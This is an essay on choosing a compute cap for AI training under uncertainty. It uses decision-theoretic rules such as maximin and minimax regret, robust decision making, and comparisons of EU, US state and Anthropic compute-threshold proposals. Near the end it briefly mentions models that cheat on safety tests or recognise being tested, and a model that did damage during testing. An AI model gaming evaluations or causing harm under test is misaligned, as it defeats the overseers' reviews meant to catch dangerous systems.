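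Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, reached a similar result for a product that may prove toxic, where the harm grows with the total amount people have consumed. They found that people should consume less now in anticipation of scientists discovering how toxic it is only if their prudence (how strongly a riskier future makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the most common family of assumptions about preferences, this again means that γ must be below 1. In one numerical example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if nobody could remove the toxin once it had built up. With γ at 2 and a toxin that could be removed, the prospect of information increased early consumption.

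Gollier and colleagues also describe Charles Kolstad's work on the opposite kind of irreversibility. If a society can't quickly scrap its investments in pollution control, the prospect of learning that pollution is harmless is a reason to invest less now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that the prospect of learning favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

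If danger begins at a sharp point and one lawful run could produce a model that spreads everywhere, a compute cap resembles Epstein's all-or-nothing choice. The prospect of learning then favours starting with a low cap, whatever people's attitude to risk. If harm builds up gradually over many runs, the model of the toxic product fits better, and the values of γ that Jones used, all above 1, point towards less caution. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions change when people can choose a level of development instead of all or nothing, as negotiators can with a cap.

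These models have a limitation that matters more for AI than the value of γ does. Epstein states that in his framework information arrives automatically as time passes, and in Gollier and colleagues' model the amount people consume doesn't affect how much scientists learn. So neither model covers the case where a government can learn about larger AI models only by training them.

### What a revision clause needs

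The procedure NIH adopted in December 1978 for changing its rules is a useful starting point. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. The committee then voted, and a named official made and published the final decision. At least six of the committee's 25 voting members had expertise in fields such as law, public health or public attitudes. After adopting this procedure, NIH revised the rules about every three months.

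A treaty couldn't leave the final decision to one country's official. MIRI's requirement that the United States and China both agree to any lasting change makes sense for raising the cap but not for lowering it. A reduction should need fewer votes, because a mistaken reduction is easier to undo than a mistaken increase.

The clause should also state in advance what evidence would justify an increase. In the example, raising the cap for the second period is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 5%, because the benefit is 10 and the possible loss is 200. Suppose that safe models always pass a certain test and that the test catches three quarters of dangerous ones. A pass would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 2.7%, which is enough to justify raising the cap. But because the test misses some dangerous models, starting low would be worth 4.25 instead of 9. If the test caught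 less than about 53% of dangerous models, a pass would not justify raising the cap. People who don't profit from larger models should choose the tests, and they should consult specialists outside AI, since NIH's first rules suffered from too little input from experts on infection.

The clause also has to set a default for when nobody can agree. Under the 1976 rules, inaction left strict limits in place after most of the reason for them had gone. A fixed compute cap becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve, so the default should be to lower it on a yearly schedule. An expiry date would prevent a low cap from becoming permanent, but the limit could then end during a deadlock with no evidence of safety, an outcome valued at −10 in the example.

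A better way to keep the cap from becoming permanent is to require a vote on raising it at fixed intervals, perhaps every year, and to require published reasons if the vote fails. NIH did something similar in 1978, when it explained in detail why it had rejected some suggested changes.

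## Three caps compared without probabilities

Most of the methods described so far need probabilities. Even the example of starting strict and loosening later assumed a 10% chance that the high cap was dangerous. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, which means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is.

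Decision theorists have rules for such cases, and an invented example shows how they apply to three caps. Suppose a government can set the cap at 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. If safe, these caps are worth 0, 10 and 20 respectively. A cap above the danger level leads to a catastrophe worth −100. The government thinks danger begins at 10^25, 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP, but has no idea which. The figures in parentheses show the regret, the gap between what a cap yields and what the best of the three would have yielded.

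| Cap | Danger at 10^25 | Danger at 10^27 | Danger at 10^29 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0) | 0 (10) | 0 (20) | 0 | 20 |
| 10^26 FLOP | −100 (100) | 10 (0) | 10 (10) | −100 | 100 |
| 10^28 FLOP | −100 (100) | −100 (110) | 20 (0) | −100 | 110 |

The maximin rule picks the cap whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax regret rule picks the cap whose largest regret is smallest. Both rules pick 10^24 FLOP here, and neither requires an estimate of how likely each danger level is.

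### Wald, Savage and Manski

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed the book in 1951 and objected that looking only at the worst case was too pessimistic. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), minimax regret grew out of that review.

The difference matters when one possible future is terrible whatever the government does. Suppose a country outside the treaty might cause a catastrophe under any cap. The outcome is −110 with the lowest cap, −109 with the middle one and −108 with the highest, because people enjoy a few more benefits before the catastrophe. Maximin now picks 10^28 FLOP because its outcome in that future is better than the lowest cap's, though only by two points. The regrets in that future are only 2, 1 and 0, so minimax regret still picks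 10^24. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason planners prefer minimax regret. In their simulation of random problems with two futures and three options, minimax regret also had slightly lower average costs, at 0.329 compared with 0.343.

The economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to public policy for decades. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025), he defends it by arguing that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every possible future. He uses it where planners can't credibly assign probabilities. Stronger assumptions would give them a definite answer, but he thinks that answer would be less believable.

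Manski shows that a planner who follows this rule will often split a population between two treatments, as an investor splits money between assets. If one treatment proves inferior, only some people have received it. Countries can't spread the risk by adopting different compute caps, because a dangerous model trained under the looser cap could harm everyone.

Savage turned against these rules. In 1954 he proved that anyone who obeys certain principles of consistent choice acts as if they had assigned a probability to every possible future. In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" statistical devices. Sunstein answers this kind of argument by saying that people's choices may imply probabilities that have no basis. He notes that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about risk, yet still face real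 uncertainty.

### When the lowest cap can also fail

The first table assumes that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is always safe. But governments might abandon such a strict agreement and race one another to train dangerous models. The next table adds this possibility as a fourth future, in which the lowest cap ends in catastrophe and the other two stay in force and prevent catastrophe.

| Cap | Danger at 10^25 | Danger at 10^27 | Danger at 10^29 | Lowest cap collapses | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
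|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0) | 0 (10) | 0 (20) | −100 (120) | −100 | 120 |
| 10^26 FLOP | −100 (100) | 10 (0) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | −100 | 100 |
| 10^28 FLOP | −100 (100) | −100 (110) | 20 (0) | 20 (0) | −100 | 110 |

Minimax regret now picks the 10^26 FLOP cap, even though the first three columns haven't changed and collapse may be unlikely. Maximin ranks all the caps equally, because each has a worst outcome of −100. If collapse had a 1% chance and the three danger levels 33% each, the average outcome would be −1 under the 10^24 cap and −26 under the 10^26 cap. The 10^26 cap would do better on average only if the chance of collapse were above about 20%, but minimax regret picks it whether that chance is 1% or 50%.

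Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose someone adds to the first table a publicly funded programme to train at 10^28 FLOP and share the benefits. It would be worth 110 if danger begins at 10^29 and −100 otherwise. The possibility of missing that gain raises the largest regret of the 10^24 cap from 20 to 110, while that of the 10^26 cap stays at 100. The programme's own largest regret is 110, so minimax regret rejects it but now picks 10^26 instead of 10^24. Anderson and Zachary warn that interested parties can exploit this weakness. An AI company could get a higher cap just by making an extravagant proposal. Maximin can't be manipulated this way and would still pick 10^24.

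Leaving a possibility off the list can be just as decisive. If the first table omitted a danger level of 10^27, the 10^28 cap would do at least as well as the 10^26 cap in both remaining futures, and a drafter would discard the 10^26 cap. Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite mistakes in drawing up the list. People can leave out real possibilities through unfounded certainty, or include so many that they ignore what they do know. Dominitz and Manski offer no formula for a realistic list, and regard the ability to draw one up as a large part of what intelligence means.

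An old alternative to maximin and minimax regret is to treat every future as equally likely, but this rule's choice also depends on which danger levels are listed. With the three original levels, it favours a cap of 10^24. If a drafter added nine levels above 10^29, it would favour 10^26, because each new level counts as another harmless outcome. Adding these near-duplicates would not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

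### Britain's electricity reserve

Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend that the country secure 47.8 gigawatts of generating capacity for the winter of 2019–20. It compared 19 scenarios, made up of five main ones and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. Each megawatt of capacity cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000.

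Anderson and Zachary found that only two of the 19 scenarios affected that figure, the one with the greatest need for capacity and the one with the least. Analysts could have changed the other 17 without changing the result, so long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary also proved more generally that when planners choose a single number and regret rises steadily on either side of the best choice, at most two scenarios determine the answer. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

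A compute cap is a single number too. Suppose, as in one of the earlier calculations, that each order of magnitude by which the cap is too high costs a, and each by which it is too low costs b. If the lowest danger level on the list is 10^L and the highest is 10^H, the largest regret is smallest at

cap exponent = (a × L + b × H) ÷ (a + b).

When a is 19 times b and the listed danger levels run from 10^24 to 10^32, minimax regret sets the cap at 10^24.4 FLOP, close to the 10^24.7 in the running example for the same stakes. But if one negotiator adds a danger level of 10^20, the cap falls to 10^20.6, however far-fetched the others think that level is. A drafter who used probabilities could give it very little weight, but under minimax regret the negotiators would argue about whether to list it at all.

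### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties and laws address the same problem with the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted a stronger version, which called for precautions even when cause and effect were not fully established and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

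The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the principle a more exact form in 2006, as a maximin rule for special circumstances. Sunstein quotes his illustration. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B. Gardiner borrowed three conditions for choosing this way from the political philosopher John Rawls:

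- nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little for what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum;
- the rejected options could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept.

He added that the threats must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

The best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle comes from Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that every course of action carries risks, including doing nothing, so the principle is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". In the second table, for example, each of the three caps leads to catastrophe in at least one future, so a rule against any option that might be catastrophic would forbid them all.

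Gardiner's version has an answer, because it counts only threats that have been shown to be realistic. If negotiators concluded that the collapse of a 10^24 cap was far-fetched, they would remove the fourth column, and the maximin choice would again be 10^24. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle, writes that all scholars working on it seem to agree on this requirement. But Sunstein notes that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a claim about its probability. The rule still needs some information about probabilities, though less than a full distribution. Ruling out collapse would also be hard to justify, because strict agreements do break down and a low cap makes cheating more tempting.

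*There is no core to precaution* criticizes Gardiner's rule on different grounds. It compares the rule with the practices that keep navigation safe and argues that no single formula captures what people mean by precaution. That is a fair criticism of the principle as a definition, but a drafter who only wants to know when maximin is reasonable can still use the three conditions.

For a compute cap, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the invented example, the gains are 10 and 20 against a loss of 100. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, simulated the years to 2045 with AI restricted to tools that assist people, then with AI agents that could replace them. With agents, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ended up about 3.6 times as large. These figures probably overstate the economic loss from a cap, because the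 simulation assumes that developers solve the safety problems and a cap would leave existing models in use. But the gains are still far too large for a government to say it cares little about them.

Sunstein has moved somewhat towards the other side since 2003. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), he endorsed special precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. In the 2024 article, he says the choice should depend on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by guarding against it. We can estimate both roughly without probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other outcome and expects modest benefits from larger models should follow maximin, if a low cap does prevent extinction.

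He also doubts that complete ignorance about probabilities is common. Officials who can't name a single figure may still agree on a range, and a range is sometimes enough. In the first table, the 10^26 cap does better on average than the 10^24 cap if the chance that danger begins at 10^25 is below about 9%. If that chance is above 20%, the 10^24 cap does better than both other caps. Negotiators who agreed that the chance was between 20% and 60% could choose 10^24 without settling on a number.

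### Testing policies against thousands of futures

Robust decision making tries to reduce the influence of any one scenario by using a great many. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for problems in which experts can't agree on how the world works or how likely each future is. Analysts use a computer model to see how each proposed policy performs in thousands of futures. They define failure, then search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. They then try to design a better policy and test it the same way. The aim is usually a policy that does well enough in many futures rather than the best one for a single forecast. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) calls this aim robust satisficing and examines whether decision theory can justify it.

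RAND has applied the method to AI. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) asked how governments could encourage economic growth from automation without greatly increasing inequality. He distinguished horizontal automation, which takes over tasks that people now do, from vertical automation, which makes already automated tasks more productive. He tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures that varied, among other things, how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. For each combination, he recorded the growth of income and inequality, the regret, and how often it achieved the desired outcome.

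All the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the government's objective. Whether horizontal automation needed equally strong incentives depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. A government could find evidence on both without forecasting the whole economy. The study also found that robustness was limited, because fewer combinations could reach higher growth targets.

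Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on a compute cap. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposed building software that would generate thousands of scenarios for AI governance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for choosing which emergency capabilities governments should build. It warns that without a process like this, governments tend to react to whichever risk gets the most attention.

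### A small trial for a cap

A version with 216 futures is small enough to count by hand. The futures combine every value of five unknowns:

- the danger level today, from 10^24 to 10^32 FLOP in tenfold steps;
- algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude or a whole order a year;
- a first revision of the cap after two years or four;
- a secret advantage of zero, one or two orders of magnitude for the best company;
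- signatories who would keep any cap, or who would abandon one below 10^25 FLOP.

A cap fails if the signatories abandon it or if a lawful run becomes dangerous before the first revision. For a cap of 10^c FLOP, the second kind of failure happens when

T − (yearly progress × years) − secret advantage ≤ c.

The last two columns of the table show how high the danger level must be today for the cap to survive. The mild case has slow progress, an early revision and no secret advantage, and the harsh case has the opposite.

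| Cap | Failures in 216 futures | Danger level needed today, mild case | Danger level needed today, harsh case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 159 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^30 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 150 | Above 10^27 | Above 10^32 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 192 | Above 10^29 | Above 10^34 |

The 10^26 cap fails least often, but only because half of the futures have signatories who would abandon the lowest cap. In the other 108 futures, the 10^24 cap fails 51 times and the 10^26 cap fails 75 times. These failure counts are not probabilities, because the trial's designer chooses how many futures of each kind to include. Choosing the cap with the fewest failures implicitly assumes that all the futures are equally likely.

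The conditions for failure don't depend on how many futures the trial contains, and they can be used to find better options. Because the signatories balk only at caps below 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 avoids that danger and fails in 126 futures. A 10^24 cap with trade penalties strong enough to stop anyone leaving would fail in 102. The penalties reduce the failures of the lowest cap by more than a third, which gives negotiators a reason to work on them before arguing about where to set the cap.

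The failure counts so far leave out lost benefits. A government could also count it as a failure if a cap is still more than four orders of magnitude below the danger level at the first revision. This adds 24 failures for the 10^24 cap with penalties and 10 for the 10^25 cap, bringing their totals to 126 and 136. Because these totals are so close, the choice between the two caps depends on whether penalties would work and how bad each kind of failure is.

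A full study would vary more unknowns, including hidden training runs and the chance that a dangerous model does no harm. It would also need a model of how governments respond to a strict cap, and nobody has good data for one. It could still help a treaty body decide what to watch. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests agreeing on signposts in advance and reconsidering the decision when one is reached. For the 10^25 cap, one signpost could be evidence that algorithms were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the cap were revised after four years and nobody had a secret advantage, it would then stay safe until the revision only if danger today began above 10^29 FLOP, instead of above 10^27.

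## The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP laws: triggers for scrutiny versus bans

No government has yet capped training compute. The European Union and several American states have laws that set compute thresholds, but these only trigger scrutiny. A developer that crosses one must report, test or take precautions, and may still train. These thresholds are poor precedents for a cap, because a number that suits a trigger will usually not suit a ban.

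### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler set out, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against hackers. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, a power that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with American bills. The Commission can order a model off the market, but the Act sets no level of compute above which training is illegal.

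President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, to describe how they protected the model from theft, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53, now in force, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or started to. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as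 built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Where the numbers came from

Neither number is based on a published estimate of where danger begins. In 2023, no known model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, so the American order was aimed at the next generation of models. The EU's 10^25 is about half of GPT-4's training compute, so it covered the leading models of the time. CSIS traces the high thresholds in American state bills to Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

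California can change its compute threshold, but the process is slow. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to act on them for the law to change.

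According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, but they don't favour 10^26 FLOP in particular. That number is hard to defend given Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already pointed out that the law missed DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. The EU could designate such a model, but SB 53 leaves out every model below its compute threshold.

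In November 2026, California published recommendations for stricter rules, none of which is law yet. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during and after training, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would be a real ban, though on a kind of research rather than an amount of compute.

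### What each mistake costs

A compute threshold can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and the consequences depend on whether crossing it triggers scrutiny or a ban. Under a trigger, the developer of a harmless model has to write a report and run some tests, whereas under a ban society loses the model. A dangerous model that falls below a trigger may still fail the developer's own tests or show up in an incident report. Governments that resort to a ban presumably don't trust these later checks, so they should assume that nothing will stop a dangerous model trained below the cap.

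An invented example shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose a harmless model is worth 100, a dangerous one does damage of 1,900, and a review costs 1. Review stops three quarters of the dangerous models it examines, and other checks would have stopped half of them anyway. Missing a dangerous model at the trigger therefore costs 25% of 1,900, or 475. A rule should cover a run if the expected cost of missing it is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, so the line belongs where

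chance of danger = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

| | Screening trigger | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of a miss | 475 | 1,900 |
| Chance of danger at the line | 0.2% | 5% |
| Level in the running example | 10^22.3 FLOP | 10^24.7 FLOP |

On the same evidence, the trigger is more than two orders of magnitude below the ban. It is lower because a false alarm does only a hundredth as much harm as under the ban, while a miss still does a quarter as much. The smaller harm from a miss would, by itself, raise the line. If review were so slow that it destroyed a quarter of a model's value, both lines would be at 10^24.7.

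Actual triggers are higher than proposed bans, rather than lower. The laws require reports at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, while the treaty drafts would forbid training at 10^24. In the running example, a run of 10^26 FLOP has a 16% chance of being dangerous. Accepting that figure and still setting the trigger at 10^26 means treating a missed dangerous model as only about five times as bad as a needless review. Algorithms were weaker in 2023, when the order was written. If they have improved threefold a year since then, the chance at 10^26 was about 4% at the time, which still implies that a missed dangerous model is only about 22 times as bad as a needless review.

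Legislators probably didn't reason this way, and some of their reasons for a higher trigger are good. A run of 10^22.3 FLOP costs about $20,000, so a full set of safety tests could cost more than the training. An agency could also receive more reports than it can read. A trigger that low makes sense only if developers who cross it just have to file a short form, with tests required starting at a higher compute level.

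Triggers and bans also differ in how they should change over time. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a trigger as well as to lower it. More small developers will cross it as chips and algorithms improve, and experience may show that the models above it are harmless. With a ban, more people could build the forbidden model as compute gets cheaper, but that is no reason to raise the limit.

### Whether compute should decide

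Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether an activity is acceptable. They would in principle prefer a limit on risk itself, as other industries have. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant each year.

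Nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to apply such a limit directly, so Koessler and her co-authors suggest using it to set limits on what models can do. A regulator or company would first choose a tolerable risk, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. Analysts would then trace how particular abilities could lead to that harm and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. A model that reached that level would need stronger safeguards before its developer could go further. Compute would only determine which models to test.

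A compute cap requires another conversion, from ability to FLOP, which loses much of the accuracy. For example, a limit on pretraining compute could not separate GPT-4o from the much stronger o1, although a limit on ability could.

The usual reply is that capability tests come too late. Heim and Koessler accept this argument for a first filter, which has to work before a model exists. MIRI's worry about containment extends the argument to bans. Koessler and her co-authors themselves list the start of a large training run among the decisions that matter most. At that point the developer can test only its earlier models, so it has to forecast what the new run will produce, and that forecast will depend partly on compute.

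Events in June 2026 give the reply some support. The Trump administration, concerned about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable 5, used export controls to bar foreigners from using it. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The government acted on capability, but only after release, and acting that late worked only because Anthropic had not published the model's parameters.

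Testing unfinished versions during training would give earlier warning, though a model can do damage during a test, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. If developers can reliably contain a dangerous model while they test it, capability is a better basis for a decision than training compute because it is closer to the harm. Otherwise compute is more useful, despite being a cruder measure, because it is available before training.

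### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about these questions in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Respondents disagreed most about whether any thresholds should be defined by training compute, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97. Opinion was divided but not polarised, since an even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would give a standard deviation of 1.

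| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A developer that crosses a compute threshold should assess the risks further | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be at least two levels of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

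In the first row, respondents came close to rejecting a compute cap, and their answers in the next two rows support a trigger. But the second most divisive statement proposed that capability thresholds should determine whether developers pause, so some of the disagreement may be about stopping development at all, whatever the measure. Respondents were much more willing to support a pause when a model crosses a "red line", meaning an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and gave that proposal an average rating of 1.27.

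Respondents in the private sector tended to oppose using compute even to select models for scrutiny, averaging −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in that sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Companies also have an interest in the answer, since they would do the reporting.

In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. One participant warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure".

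Schuett and colleagues drew many of their experts from the OECD's own network and call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. The survey predates the disclosure about the Claude models and most of the growth in reinforcement learning, both of which have weakened the link between pretraining compute and ability. Support for compute thresholds may therefore be lower today.

### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

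In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a national law in its Advanced AI Framework. The law would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and publish a risk report at least every six months. An agency would review the criteria every year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests a capability threshold may then make more sense.

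The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as the companies covered. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

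David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he added in late November that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones.

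Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A well-funded startup can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs roughly $10 million, but regular risk reports and outside evaluations could be a serious expense for that startup. The June framework, however, would exempt it until it met the revenue or spending test, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is not small. Sacks's objection therefore has much force only if the bill drops those tests, and restoring them would fix the problem without raising the compute level.

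Anthropic's disclosure a few days later also seems to weaken his comparison with the frontier, because most of the company's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed 10^25 FLOP, not a hundred times. Higher review costs alone don't justify a much higher trigger either. If review consumed a tenth of a model's value instead of a hundredth, the trigger in the invented example would rise from 10^22.3 to 10^23.9 FLOP.

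Safety advocates attacked the same bill for the opposite reason. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, partly because it would make blocking a model easier. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. The two complaints are compatible, since a bill can require reports from too many developers and still make a dangerous model too hard to block.

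### A low trigger with a higher ban

A law or treaty can use compute thresholds both to trigger scrutiny and to impose a ban. MIRI's draft does this, with supervision from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24. Anthropic's framework pairs a compute trigger with a power to block models, but use of that power would depend on evaluation results, and the remedies concern release and use rather than training.

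A ban can start at a higher compute threshold if models below it are reviewed, because review will catch some of the dangerous models that the ban misses. The next table uses the same invented costs as before and varies how many dangerous models review stops before they do harm.

| Share of dangerous models that review stops | Best level for the ban |
|---|---|
| None | 10^24.7 FLOP |
| 25% | 10^25.0 FLOP |
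| 50% | 10^25.4 FLOP |
| 75% | 10^26.1 FLOP |
| 90% | 10^27.2 FLOP |

Someone who trusts capability tests could therefore accept a ban near 10^27 FLOP as a backstop, while someone who thinks the tests come too late would want it near 10^25. Early improvements in review make little difference, since raising the share from zero to 25% moves the ban by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, while raising it from 75% to 90% moves it by 1.1. The higher shares are hard to reach when models cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested.

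To turn one of today's triggers into a ban, a government would first have to make the duty apply before training begins. California's transparency report is due when a model is released, which is too late to prevent training. The 2023 order came closer to what a ban would require, because it made companies report planned runs. Inspectors would also need a way to check those plans against how the chips are used, since a company has much more to gain by hiding a forbidden run than by skipping a report.

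A ban would also have to drop the exemptions for small companies. They make sense for a trigger, because a needless review costs a small firm proportionately more. But a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer earns less than $500 million a year, and large companies could get around the ban by paying exempt ones to do their training. The ban would have to apply abroad too, whereas a reporting law can be useful even if only one state has it.

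Triggers can supply some of the evidence that a ban lacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. If developers had to report compute totals and test results together, regulators could measure how much ability the best companies get from each FLOP, and use that measurement in place of the allowance for secret methods. They can't use SB 53 to do this for most of the recent Claude models, because those models' training compute is below its trigger. Lowering the trigger to 10^25 FLOP or below would therefore help even a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a ban.
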